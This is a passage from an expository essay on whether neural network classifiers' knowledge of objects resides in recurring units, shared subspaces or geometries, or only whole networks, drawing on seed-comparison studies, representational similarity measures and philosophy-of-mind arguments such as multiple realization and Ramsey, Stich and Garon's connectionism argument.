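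The toy networks A and B would do the opposite. Their axes are 45 degrees apart, the worst angle for matching two units with two others. Their matching score is 0.71, but after a random rotation it would average about 0.90 (ignoring the signs of the correlations). The axes of real networks agree better than chance, so the toy example is misleading about them in at least this respect.

However, a layer can score better than chance even if many of its units are unmatched. Suppose a layer has 100 units, of which 10 have a perfect partner in the other run and 90 have a correlation of 0.2 with theirs, and that after a random rotation every unit's correlation is 0.2. The score then falls from 0.28 to 0.20, which is clear evidence for privileged axes even though 90% of the units have no real counterpart. The size of the drop therefore matters, as does the gap between the original score and the best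 score any rotation could achieve. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured both in language models. They found that the original axes scored only slightly better than random ones and far below the best possible. Citing later work by Khosla and colleagues, they add that the axes of convolutional vision networks come much closer to the best. The effect in vision is therefore probably not marginal, but it is still an average over units.

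### Why a ReLU blocks free rotation

Khosla and Williams suggest that activation functions single out the unit axes, because a ReLU acts on each unit separately. In the wheel-and-window example, B's outgoing weights could undo the rotation of its hidden units if there were no activation function. Now suppose that every hidden unit has a ReLU, and that w and v can take any value from −1 to 1, depending on how clearly the picture shows a wheel and a window.

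A's units become ReLU(w) and ReLU(v), and its car score is their sum. B's units become ReLU((w + v)/√2) and ReLU((w − v)/√2). Before the ReLU, the two networks still differ only by a rotation and reflection. The table shows what happens as w increases and v stays at 0.5, with B's units multiplied by √2 to cancel the division by √2.

| w | A's car score | B's car unit × √2 | B's bicycle unit × √2 |
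|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A's car score is flat until w reaches 0 and then rises, so its graph bends at 0. B's car unit bends at −0.5 and its bicycle unit bends at 0.5. Any weighted sum of B's units is a straight line between those points, so no choice of outgoing weights can give B a bend at 0 and reproduce A's score. B would have to include a unit that switches on at w = 0 whatever the value of v, and that unit would be A's wheel unit, up to a constant multiple.

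### Hard tasks and few solutions

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned this observation into a set of theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They built on the informal contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had proposed to explain why artificial networks resemble brains. According to this principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions for a network of a given size, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. XOR, which Theiss and colleagues' tiny networks solved in six distinct ways, is an easy task because it fixes the right answer for only four inputs. Recognizing a thousand kinds of object in photographs constrains a network far more.

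The theorems compare preactivations, which are the weighted sums that units receive before the activation function. Let z be the vector of preactivations at a layer of network A. The layer is weakly aligned with the same layer of network B if a single map E(z) = Tz + a gives B's preactivations for every input, and E never sends two different vectors to the same place. This is the sort of correspondence that linear regression looks for. The layer is strongly aligned if the units also pair off, so that each B unit's preactivation is a constant multiple of its partner's:

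E(z)_π(j) = α_j z_j, with α_j ≠ 0

Here π(j) is the unit in B paired with unit j in A. In a ReLU network α_j can be negative, so under this definition a unit and its mirror image count as the same axis, even though one switches on exactly where the other switches off.

Strong alignment sounds like a much stricter condition than weak alignment. Yamins and Nayebi proved that, for the axes a network uses, weak alignment at two neighbouring layers guarantees it. In a ReLU network, an axis counts as used if the inputs include some on each side of the unit's switching boundary and the unit has a nonzero outgoing weight. (The formal definition also requires that no other unit has the same boundary.) The proof extends the wheel-and-window argument:

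1. As the input crosses the switching boundary of a used unit in A, A's next layer changes slope. The size of the change depends on the unit's outgoing weights, so it isn't zero.
2. The next layers of A and B are also weakly aligned. A map that never merges two vectors can't flatten a bend, so B's next layer must bend at the same place.
3. B's next layer can bend only where one of B's own units switches. B therefore has a unit with the same switching boundary.
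4. Two linear functions (with constants) that are zero in exactly the same places are multiples of each other. The two units are therefore strongly aligned.

How many units this covers depends on the task. Let d be the number of units in A's layer, and let m be the smallest number of used axes with which any network of that design can solve the task to the required accuracy. A must use at least m axes, and each of them has its own counterpart in B. The share of A's units with a counterpart, which Yamins and Nayebi call AxisAlign, therefore satisfies

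AxisAlign ≥ m/d

For example, if a layer has 256 units and the task can't be solved using fewer than 64 axes, at least 25% of the units (64/256) are aligned. The true figure may be higher, because every axis that A uses has a counterpart, including any it didn't need for the task.

Real networks are never exactly weakly aligned. For approximate alignment, the guaranteed share is m/d minus a penalty that grows with the square of the errors in the two linear maps. If the penalty equals 32 units in the example, the guarantee drops to 12.5%, and if it equals 64, there is no guarantee. The penalty also depends on a constant that Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated for any standard design, so nobody can yet work out what percentage of the units in two trained classifiers the theorem guarantees to match.

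### From the output back to the first layer

The first theorem assumes weak alignment at two neighbouring layers. Another theorem assumes it at only one late layer, which could be the label scores, and works backwards from there.

Each network computes its activity at the late layer as b + Σ_j v_j φ(g_j(x)), where φ is the activation function, g_j(x) is the preactivation of unit j in the layer below for input x, v_j is that unit's set of outgoing weights, and b is a constant. If the late layers are weakly aligned, the two networks give two such sums for the same function. Yamins and Nayebi call a layer minimal if its units make distinguishable contributions and none are redundant. They proved that when the layers are minimal, the two sums must use the same functions g_j, except for a set of weight settings with zero volume. The units of the layer below therefore match. The same argument then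 applies to the layer below that one, and so on towards the input.

This is the strongest form of the case for recurring units. If its conditions hold, two networks that compute the same scores over a rich enough range of inputs must have the same units. Premises (1) and (2) then can't both be true, as long as "the same capacity" means computing the same function.

The approximate version is much weaker in deep networks. It guarantees that the share of units matched to accuracy θ is at least 1 − e²ΠL²/((1 − θ)²d), where e is the mismatch at the late layer, d is the number of units in the earlier layer, and each L limits how much an error can grow in one step back. Suppose that L = 2 at every step, the earlier layer has 256 units and lies five steps back, and θ = 0.9. To guarantee that 75% of the units match, e must then be at most 0.025, and each further step back halves that limit. These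 numbers are only illustrative, but two classifiers that merely have the same accuracy may well disagree by more than this.

### What happens between two seeds

The name "zippering" comes from *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025). Thobani and colleagues trained AlexNet-like networks from different seeds and tried to predict each network's activity from another's, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They trained the networks without labels, although Yamins and Nayebi describe them as trained to categorize images. The method was contrastive learning, which teaches a network to tell altered copies of one picture from other pictures. Thobani and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with a noisy softplus. Softplus, log(1 + e^t), is a smooth version of the ReLU.

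At every layer, the preactivations of two networks were close to linearly related. The linear relationship was noticeably weaker after the activation function, especially in the middle layers, but strong again at the next layer's preactivations. Thobani and colleagues could predict activity after the activation function much better if they inverted the softplus, applied a linear map, and then reapplied the softplus. A seven-layer network trained on a million activity patterns did hardly any better than this, so there was little left to predict.

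Yamins and Nayebi take the zip pattern as evidence that networks encode the information they need along shared axes and that each layer removes what is specific to the seed. The near-linear preactivations fit the theory's starting assumption, but the rest of the result fits poorly with the view that units recur. If every softplus unit had a counterpart with the same preactivation, activity would match as well after the softplus as before it. It matches less well, so many units must lack counterparts. Soft matching, which pairs single units, was also the worst predictor that Thobani and colleagues tried, both on these networks and between the brains of different mice.

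They suspect that the correspondence between networks is looser than a match between single units but tighter than an unrestricted linear map. Privileged axes might confine the linear map to particular subspaces, so that small groups of units correspond even where single units don't. That would preserve part of the view, but with groups of units recurring instead of single units.

### Do real classifiers meet the conditions?

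Most of the theory's force depends on networks being minimal, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks are. They point out that a network can have far more weights than it needs without having far more units than it needs. A ResNet's layers are fairly narrow for the number of things it has to recognize, and larger models keep improving, which suggests that they use their extra capacity. Yamins and Nayebi therefore expect m/d to be moderate or high in many real networks. They also suggest ways to test this, such as removing units or retraining a network with a narrower layer until it fails.

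The matching results make a high value hard to reconcile with close alignment. In Li and colleagues' AlexNets, only about 30 of the 384 channels in conv4 had even a moderately good partner. If the exact theorem applied to conv4 (and few of the missing partners were mirror images), the number of channels the task forces it to use could be at most about 30. Otherwise, the networks must be too far from weak alignment for the theorem to imply much about them. In either case, the theorem doesn't explain away the unmatched channels.

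A defender can answer that the theorem covers only axes the task needs, and that an axis the task doesn't need is a poor candidate for where a network keeps its knowledge of cars. This is fair, but "used" means less here than it does in Harding's criteria. A used axis only has to affect the next layer, and it doesn't have to carry information about any recognizable object. InceptionV1's mixed cat-and-car unit could easily be a used axis, in which case the theorem predicts that it recurs as reliably as a clean car unit would. The 2026 scale study instead found mixed units concentrated among those that don't recur. If those mixed units do useful work, as superposition implies, then the networks in that study are not the minimal, closely aligned solutions that the theorems describe. The study doesn't contradict the theorems, because it compared models trained on different tasks, but the two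 support the view for different reasons and neither confirms the other.

Transformers raise a separate problem. Each block of a transformer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, and no activation function acts on that total one coordinate at a time. In an idealized transformer, rotating the whole stream and adjusting every weight that reads from it or writes to it leaves the output unchanged. Yamins and Nayebi therefore conclude that the coordinates of the residual stream need not match between runs, even when the streams are weakly aligned. They use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no sign of privileged axes in vision transformers. Their theorems do cover the hidden units inside each block, which have activation functions, and attention heads, which move information between positions. The scale study examined hidden units inside the blocks, where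 the theory predicts recurrence.

Even the residual stream's axes may not be completely arbitrary. de Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models. The average matching score was 0.27 before rotation and 0.25 after it, a small difference that appeared in every pair of models they compared. Two models that differed only in their seeds scored 0.30 before rotation. In a separate comparison of seeds at five model sizes, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew throughout it, mostly late in training. Yamins and Nayebi's theory doesn't predict this advantage. One possible cause is Adam, a common training method that adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately. This makes training depend on the choice of axes, even though the network's design doesn't favor any.

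### Knowledge in a type of unit

Where units recur across training runs, we can ascribe knowledge to a type of unit, meaning units from different runs that respond alike and that later layers use in the same way. We can then say that networks of a certain design, trained on certain images, have a curve detector that carries information about curves. Unit 17 in one run and unit 203 in another are instances of this detector, and the seed determines only where each one is located. This also meets the demand behind premise (3) of the argument, because a type that appears in every run can help explain why networks of that kind recognize something.

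Curve detectors are good candidates for such a type. The evidence for a car unit is less direct. The two searches for Rosetta Neurons didn't compare runs that differ only in their seeds, and Khosla and Williams's scores are averages over whole layers. Unit matching is also weaker in the deeper layers, where units for whole objects would be. Showing that a car unit recurs would require finding one in one run, matching it to units in many other runs using one set of images, and checking that the matched units respond alike to new images.

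The view explains less when a unit has no counterpart in other runs. Its defenders have to say that such a unit is either surplus or a mixture, and removing the unit tests whether it is surplus. If a car unit had no counterpart and was not a mixture, and removing it ruined the network's recognition of cars, the network would need a unit that other runs do without, and the view would be wrong about that unit.

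## The view that the shared thing is a subspace or a geometry

No unit in toy network A has a close partner in B, but both networks place the four kinds of picture at the corners of a square of the same size. Pictures that share one feature are 2 apart, and pictures that share neither are 2.83 apart. Only the axes differ between the two arrangements. Those who think real networks share a subspace or a geometry take this to be the normal case. They hold that the arrangement of objects in a layer's activity recurs from run to run, with cars near trucks and far from cats, for example. On their view, knowledge of cars belongs to a population of units, or to a subspace of its activity, so they reject premise (2) of the argument from different realizations.

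This view fits the matching results, in which measures that ignore rotation scored far higher in deep layers than one-to-one matching did. Philosophers had the same idea decades earlier, in an argument about meaning.

### Churchland's state space

If each unit in a layer is treated as an axis of a space, the layer's response to an input is a point in that space. In the 1980s Paul Churchland argued that these points capture meaning, and that the closer two states' points are, the more similar the states are in meaning. His theory is known as state-space semantics.

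Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness is defined only within a single space. Comparing two people's concepts of a dog requires their spaces to have the same dimensions, but deciding when two dimensions are the same is the old problem of deciding when two meanings are the same. A version of this problem arises between training runs. If the units of one run have no counterparts in another, the runs share no axes, and positions in their two spaces can't be compared.

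In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied that one should compare the distances between points instead of their positions. They recorded each network's hidden activity for the same m inputs, computed the m(m − 1)/2 distances between the resulting points, and correlated one network's list of distances with the other's. The correlation doesn't depend on what the axes stand for or how many there are, and it doesn't change when either space is shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled.

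Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that sorted 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four codes, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three codes described the light that a sample reflected at 12 wavelengths. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a list ordered by color. For each code, they trained five networks with three hidden units, starting from different random weights. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same code and above 0.8 between networks that used different wavelength codes.

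The agreement between codes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three wavelength codes were already correlated with one another, two of them almost perfectly. A second experiment, which varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10, gives better evidence. Only networks with at least three hidden units learned the task. Those trained on wavelengths had an average correlation of 0.93 with each other but only 0.23 with the input patterns, so they had not simply copied the arrangement from the input. However, the correlation between networks trained on wavelengths and networks trained on list numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, but it may also mean that networks can learn the same five categories while arranging the individual samples in many different ways.

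They published a fuller version in 2000. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea 2003) reports that this version compared only the order of the distances, from the closest pair of samples to the most distant. Networks with three or more hidden units again had similar arrangements, whatever their size.

### Does the same arrangement mean the same thing?

Churchland adopted this approach in 1998. He now held that a point's content depends on its position relative to other contentful points and on its causal relations to stable features of the world. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, answered that he had confused two kinds of space. Each axis of a neural space is a neuron, while each axis of a semantic space is a property, such as how heavy something is. Laakso and Cottrell had compared neural spaces, so it takes a further argument to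 show that matching neural states in two brains have the same content.

Fodor and Lepore also doubted that the method identifies matching neural states. Suppose a pattern of activity in a small brain has the function of causing flight. If the same neurons, connected to one another in the same way, are part of a larger brain, the pattern may not have that function, because its function also depends on what else the neurons connect to. Likewise, an arrangement could recur in every training run and still play no part in recognition if later layers did not use it. Fodor and Lepore added that Churchland had really answered a question about multiple realization, like how tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers.

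Shea's theory supplies some of the missing argument. He proposes that clusters of points carry a network's content. Training tends to gather the points for correctly handled inputs into clusters, and nearby points give the next layer similar input. In NETtalk, a 1980s network that converted English text into speech sounds, the hidden activity separated vowels from consonants. For Shea, a cluster represents a property that its members share, that distinguishes them from members of other clusters, and that is relevant to the network's task. Two networks with different units can therefore both have a cluster for red.

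On this account, clusters can have the same content without being arranged in the same way. Shea regards a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as sufficient for shared content, provided that the networks form clusters and were trained on the same task and samples. A high score isn't necessary, because two networks could both have clusters for the five colors but place them differently. This version of the view is more modest and easier to defend, since it requires a car cluster to recur but not always at the same distance from the truck cluster.

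The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection, from Francisco Calvo Garzón. Two people know such different things about their grandmothers that their activity patterns for the concept of a grandmother would hardly be similar. This is less of a problem for training runs that differ only in their seeds, because they use the same pictures.

### Similarity matrices and CKA

Neuroscientists now use much the same method under the name representational similarity analysis. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models, but it is hard to say which model unit corresponds to which recording channel. They avoid this problem with a representational dissimilarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every image. The entry d_ij is the distance between the layer's responses to images i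 and j. A similarity matrix records closeness instead of distance.

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, compare two networks by their representational consistency:

consistency(X, Y) = [corr(d_ij in X, d_ij in Y)]²

The correlation runs over all pairs of different images. A consistency of 0.44 means that the two networks' distances share 44% of their variance.

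Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks' matrices of similarities between images. In its simplest form, it subtracts each unit's mean activation, then computes the similarity of two images by multiplying their activations unit by unit and summing the products. It then treats each matrix as a list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if the matrices are identical up to scale. Mehrer and colleagues report that Simon Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA, used it to identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights. The method worked best in early and middle layers.

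Toy networks A and B score 1 on both consistency and CKA. A and C also compute the same outputs for every picture, but their consistency is only 0.28 (using straight-line distance) and their CKA is 0.82. Networks can therefore have the same capacity without having the same geometry, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the measure.

### Ten runs that agree about categories but not about images

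Mehrer and colleagues trained networks of two convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, ten of each. Networks of the same design saw the training images in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9% for the nine-layer design, All-CNN-C, and from 77.6% to 78.95% for the seven-layer design, All-CNN-7.

They then showed every network 1,000 test images, 100 from each category. For each layer, they measured the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of images, as 1 minus the correlation between the patterns, which gave 499,500 distances. Each design had ten networks, and so 45 pairs of networks to compare. The first layers were highly similar across networks, but consistency fell with depth, to 71% in All-CNN-7 and 44% in All-CNN-C. The drop was about as large as when they trained networks on separate sets of images from the same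 categories.

To find out where the disagreement came from, they averaged the activity for the 100 images in each category and compared the distances between the ten averages, or category centers. In the final layer of All-CNN-C, the centers were far more consistent than the individual images:

| Distance measure | Individual images | Category centers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation distance | 0.44 | 0.88 |
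| Euclidean (straight-line) distance | 0.74 | 0.95 |

To test whether averaging alone had produced this result by smoothing out differences, Mehrer and colleagues averaged randomly chosen groups of images instead of real categories. Consistency was lower, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.81. Distances between images of the same category were about as inconsistent across runs as the full set. So the categories are arranged in largely the same way in each run, but which cars are most alike differs. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that the training task doesn't determine the similarities among cars, because a classifier only has to separate them from everything else.

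This is fairly good support for a claim about car knowledge, because recognizing a car requires telling it apart from other kinds of object, and the shared part of the geometry concerns the relations between kinds. But ten categories are few, and the final layer is a special case. It has one channel for each category, so the training labels determine which channels correspond. In this layer the units have obvious counterparts but the detailed geometry differs, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the view were right.

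The 44% figure is also not typical of all networks. Ten AlexNets trained on ImageNet were least consistent in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and reached 84% in the layer before the output. Training methods also affect consistency. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the consistency of All-CNN-C's final layer rose from 44% to about 65% at the best setting.

Consistency in that layer was highest after the first epoch and fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two. The consistency of the category centers started higher and fell in a similar way. Kapoor and colleagues, who used a different measure, did not report this kind of decline after the first epoch. The decline suggests that what a network learns later, as it gets better at recognizing objects, is at least partly specific to that network.

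### Counting the shared dimensions

A matrix gives one score for a whole layer. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) broke each layer's activity into principal components to find out which parts recur. These components are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the variation they account for. Chen and Bonner trained 20 ResNet-18 classifiers from different random starting weights and obtained 36,596 components across their layers. Before the analysis, they kept only each channel's largest activation anywhere in the image, so the results cover what a network detected but not where.

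They tried to predict each component from a weighted sum of another network's activity, and tested the prediction on images they had not used to fit it. A component's universality is its median correlation with the predictions from the other 19 networks. Scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1, but most were near 0, meaning that no other run had a component much like that one, and a small set were near 1. Even the deepest layers tested had some highly universal components.

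Training runs could share most of a layer's variation even if most of its components were idiosyncratic. Chen and Bonner kept every component, including the many that account for very little of the activity, and universal components tended to be among the largest. But universality doesn't show that training produced a component, because twenty untrained networks also had some universal components. In the layer before the output, these mainly tracked simple properties such as broad changes in brightness.

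Trained networks share more than this. Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal components of the layer before the output in a separate set of nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks. These components grouped images by subject, such as people, animals, food and sports, and the distances between images correlated at 0.37 with distances based on written captions. For the 100 least universal components, the correlation was 0.00.

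In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined the content of shared dimensions on a larger scale, using 162 vision models and 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. The models differed in design, training images and training task as well as in seed. A dimension that recurs among them is therefore robust to more than a change of seed, but one that doesn't recur might still appear in every run of the same model.

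Their method has three steps.

1. For each model, compute the similarity of every pair of images from their activity in the layer before the output: S_ij = exp(−|z_i − z_j|²/2σ²). Here z_i is the activity for image i, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
2. Find a table W with 50 columns and no negative numbers such that WWᵀ is as close as possible to S. Each column is a dimension, and its entries give the strength of that dimension in each image. Two images count as similar if they are strong on the same dimensions.
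3. Match the 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model. The universality of a dimension is its average similarity to its partners:

universality(m, k) = (1/(M − 1)) Σ cos²(w_mk, w_m′π(k))

Here w_mk is dimension k of model m, π(k) is its partner in model m′, M is the number of models, and the sum runs over the other models. Dimensions without negative entries always overlap somewhat, so Mahner and colleagues corrected the scores for chance.

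The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. In practice, even perfect recurrence would score below 1, because repeated runs of the same model agreed only up to about 0.84.

Human raters looked at the images that were strongest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They judged 78% of the least universal dimensions to have no recognizable theme, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Among the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped images by meaning, or by both meaning and appearance. The kind of object in the picture accounted for about 78% of the variance in the most universal tenth of dimensions. In the least universal tenth, about 71% of the variance was between pictures of the same kind of object. (A figure caption in the study describes both percentages as variance within categories. This must be a slip, because the main text and the reported correlation of 0.63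 between universality and grouping by category both contradict it.)

This resembles Mehrer and colleagues' finding, at a much larger scale, that networks are more alike in how they represent kinds of object than in how they represent differences within a kind. But the shared dimensions are only part of the geometry, and model-specific dimensions explain about as much of a model's similarity structure. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn from the description of its model and measured how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the similarity matrix. The loss was practically unrelated to the dimension's universality, with a correlation of 0.01.

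Chen and Bonner found that universal components tended to be large, but they counted thousands of components, many of them tiny. Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 dimensions per model, so the uninterpretable ones can't be dismissed as negligible. Those dimensions might contain features in superposition, which Mahner and colleagues say their method can't separate. They might also have no effect on the output, since the test measured each dimension's contribution to the similarity matrix and not to recognition. A model's average universality was unrelated to its ImageNet accuracy, so there is no sign that models with more of the common dimensions recognize objects better.

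### Same arrangement, different features

Two networks can have the same geometry because they detect the same features, or because they detect different features that happen to occur together. Suppose toy network D has a road unit and a sky unit in place of A's wheel and window units. If wheels and roads always appear together in the test pictures, and so do windows and sky, then A and D have identical activity. Their matrices match perfectly, and so do their units. A picture of a car in a showroom would distinguish the networks, because A's wheel unit would be on and D's road unit would be off.

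In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that the method can lead to incorrect inferences about mechanism, which could explain why comparisons of networks with primate vision have produced contradictory results. Kapoor and colleagues found that deep layers align less well on sketches, silhouettes and other altered images, as one would expect if runs partly relied on different features that coincide in ordinary photographs. This isn't proof, because accuracy also fell on those images, and two networks could be failing in different ways.

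A high score can also come from a small part of the activity. Chen and Bonner reduced trained networks to their five or ten most universal components and compared the resulting matrices with those from human brain scans. The scores hardly fell, and on average rose slightly, so the comparison had evidently depended very little on the other components. Two runs could likewise have similar matrices because they share a few dominant dimensions, even if the features that distinguish a car from a van are in the other dimensions.

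### Is a geometry a part of a network?

To say that part of a network knows something, we have to name the part. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) describes the dissimilarity matrix as a summary statistic that abstracts from the roles of individual neurons. That is why the matrix can be used to compare networks, but it also makes the matrix a poor candidate for something that knows about cars. The matrix is a table of distances that describes a layer, and nobody can remove it from a network to see what happens. The layer is a component, but saying that a whole layer knows about cars tells us little, since in a simple feedforward network all the information about the picture passes through every layer.

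A subspace is a better candidate, because researchers can remove it and leave the rest of the layer intact. The geometry can help locate it. In A, the direction from the average of all pictures to the average of those with both a wheel and a window is the equal mix of the two units. In B, the direction calculated the same way is the car unit. The earlier ablations showed that removing the mix from A or the car unit from B eliminates only the car score, so the same method finds a component that does the same job in each network.

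The recipe works less well when the geometry differs. In C, removing the direction it gives leaves the bicycle score unchanged but turns the car score into (v − w)/3 instead of zero. C's second unit carries the car score, but the recipe misses it because C's arrangement is skewed. How a component is used depends on which weighted sums the next layer takes, and the distances between pictures don't determine those sums.

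In real classifiers, the consistent category centers suggest a subspace to test. Ten centers lie in a subspace of at most nine dimensions, which may be a small part of a layer with hundreds of units. If removing that subspace destroyed recognition in every run, and removing other subspaces of the same size did not, that would be good evidence that it carries the knowledge. Mehrer and colleagues compared activity without removing anything, so their results show that the arrangement of the centers recurs but not that the networks rely on it. Stitching the early layers of one run to the later layers of another would also test whether they do.

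## The view that only the whole network has the knowledge

The search for a shared subspace could also fail, since two runs might recognize cars equally well without any unit, direction or subspace doing the same job in both. Those who think only the whole network has the knowledge would not be surprised. They hold that the network recognizes cars but no part of it knows about them, and they take the variety among runs as evidence. They accept all three premises of the argument from different realizations, so they have to defend premise (3), that a part carrying the knowledge would recur in every network that has the capacity. Most of the material for that defense comes from the philosophy of mind.

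### Putnam and Fodor

Putnam used his argument about pain against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. The theory's defenders regarded these identities as laws of nature, so if they were right, every creature that can feel pain would have to share a single kind of physical state. The example of octopuses made that very unlikely.

A defender could reply that pain is the whole list of physical states that realize it: one in humans, or another in octopuses, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on multiple realizability, Fodor answered in 1974 that such a list is very unlikely to be a kind that any physical science recognizes, or to appear in any of its laws. The string "1 1 2" contains two types of numeral but three tokens, or individual occurrences. Fodor denied that types of mental state correspond to types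 of physical state, but he accepted that every token mental event, such as a particular pain, is a physical event.

Like Putnam's argument, Fodor's therefore leaves open whether one training run's knowledge of cars is located in one of its parts.

David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 that identity claims carry an unstated restriction. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can both be true if they are about different weeks, and pain could likewise be one state in humans and another in mollusks. But the restrictions can keep narrowing until each claim covers one individual at one time, which is hard to reconcile with the generality of science. With training runs, this happens immediately, because every seed might need its own claim. This problem is probably the best motivation for premise (3).

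### Two networks that store "dogs have fur"

The best-known argument of this kind about neural networks comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They began with three ordinary assumptions about beliefs. Beliefs have content. They are discrete, so Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. And a belief can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. When the butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the train, Clouseau concludes that he is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

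Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that stores information without any of this discreteness. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs encoded a subject, such as dogs, and the other eight a predicate, such as having fur. They trained it on 16 propositions, ten true and six false, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

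The network has 68 weights and five biases (a bias is a constant added to a unit's weighted sum). Many of these 73 numbers contribute to every answer, and each helps store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no distinct part of the network represents "dogs have fur", and that it makes no sense to ask whether that stored proposition played a role in a particular answer.

They trained a second network in the same way, with one more proposition, "fish have eggs". The differences between the two networks were spread throughout the weights, whereas if each proposition had its own place, the second network should have looked like the first with something added. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would indefinitely many others trained on slightly different lists. Yet these networks have "no projectable features in common" that connectionist theory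 can describe, where a projectable feature is one that can figure in scientific generalizations. The networks form an unwieldy list of the kind Fodor described, and he suggested putting the point this way.

They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them do not exist. Someone who thinks the whole network has the knowledge can draw a weaker conclusion, that the network does store "dogs have fur" but no discrete part of it is the belief.

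Ramsey and colleagues answered three attempts to find such a part:

- **A hidden code.** A computer can scatter a sentence across its memory and still store it separately from other sentences, and a network might do the same. They conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely.
- **The pattern of activity.** "Dogs have fur" produces the hidden activations (21, 75, 73, 12), which could be the belief. They replied that a belief can last for years, while this pattern lasts only as long as the network is processing the proposition.
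- **The disposition to produce that pattern.** This does last. But the same weights underlie the dispositions for all the propositions, so one cannot be active while another is idle.

The comparison of the two networks is weaker evidence than it appears, because Ramsey and colleagues compared the weights without first matching the hidden units. Four hidden units can be ordered in 24 ways, so reordering may account for some of the differences. The networks also share at least one describable feature. The output unit takes a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so in each network a single direction of hidden activity separates the true propositions from the false ones.

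That direction encodes the network's answer for every proposition, so it is not the belief that dogs have fur. Image classifiers can have the discreteness that the proposition networks lack. They have a separate score for each label, and the weights leading to the car score pick out a direction for cars in particular. A car unit also avoids the objections to patterns and dispositions, because it still exists between pictures, it is active for some pictures and not for others, and removing it can affect one label without affecting the rest, as in toy network B.

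### Describing networks at a higher level

Several philosophers replied that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for the common element at the wrong level. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that even if no discrete part represents a proposition, it doesn't follow that the representation plays no causal role. That would follow only if a representation had to be a discrete part to cause anything, and other sciences don't require this of causes. Molecular geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anemia, and the gene has a distinct role in their theory. The complex chemical structure that realizes it may have no distinct role in biochemistry, but nobody concludes that the gene has no effects or isn't real.

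Egan also cites a small network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over the network. In that network, at least, distributed storage does not prevent adding or removing one belief separately.

In *Dealing in Futures*, the philosopher Andy Clark considered a network with a distinct region of its activity space for a particular state of affairs, such as a mouse eating sesame seeds. He found it hard to see why that region would not correspond to the belief that the mouse is eating them. In a separate exchange, Stich reports Clark's claim that individual beliefs can have effects even when their storage is "inextricably mushy". Laakso and Cottrell's work on distances suggested that regions can also be compared across networks with different units.

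These replies support ascribing beliefs to a system more than they support ascribing knowledge to its parts. Egan's defense works even if no component corresponds to a belief, so someone who ascribes knowledge only to whole networks can accept all of it. Clark himself doubted that single networks would have regions for such familiar contents. He expected everyday descriptions to refer, at best, to global properties of systems made up of many networks, each handling some unfamiliar fragment of the task.

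### The same labels from different layers

The closest counterpart in vision is a result by Dong, Liu and Hu (2020), in *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex*. Neuroscientists were using trained classifiers as models of the inferotemporal cortex, which many regard as the last stage of object recognition in primates. Dong and colleagues asked whether training for accuracy alone leads to a unique representation of objects. They compared activity in the last hidden layer by a lenient standard, counting two representations as the same if a linear map relates them.

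Their theoretical argument uses the fact that a classifier picks the label with the highest score.

1. Take a function that always increases but is not a straight line, such as squaring a number and keeping its sign. Applied to scores of 3, 1 and −2 for car, van and cat, it gives 9, 1 and −4.
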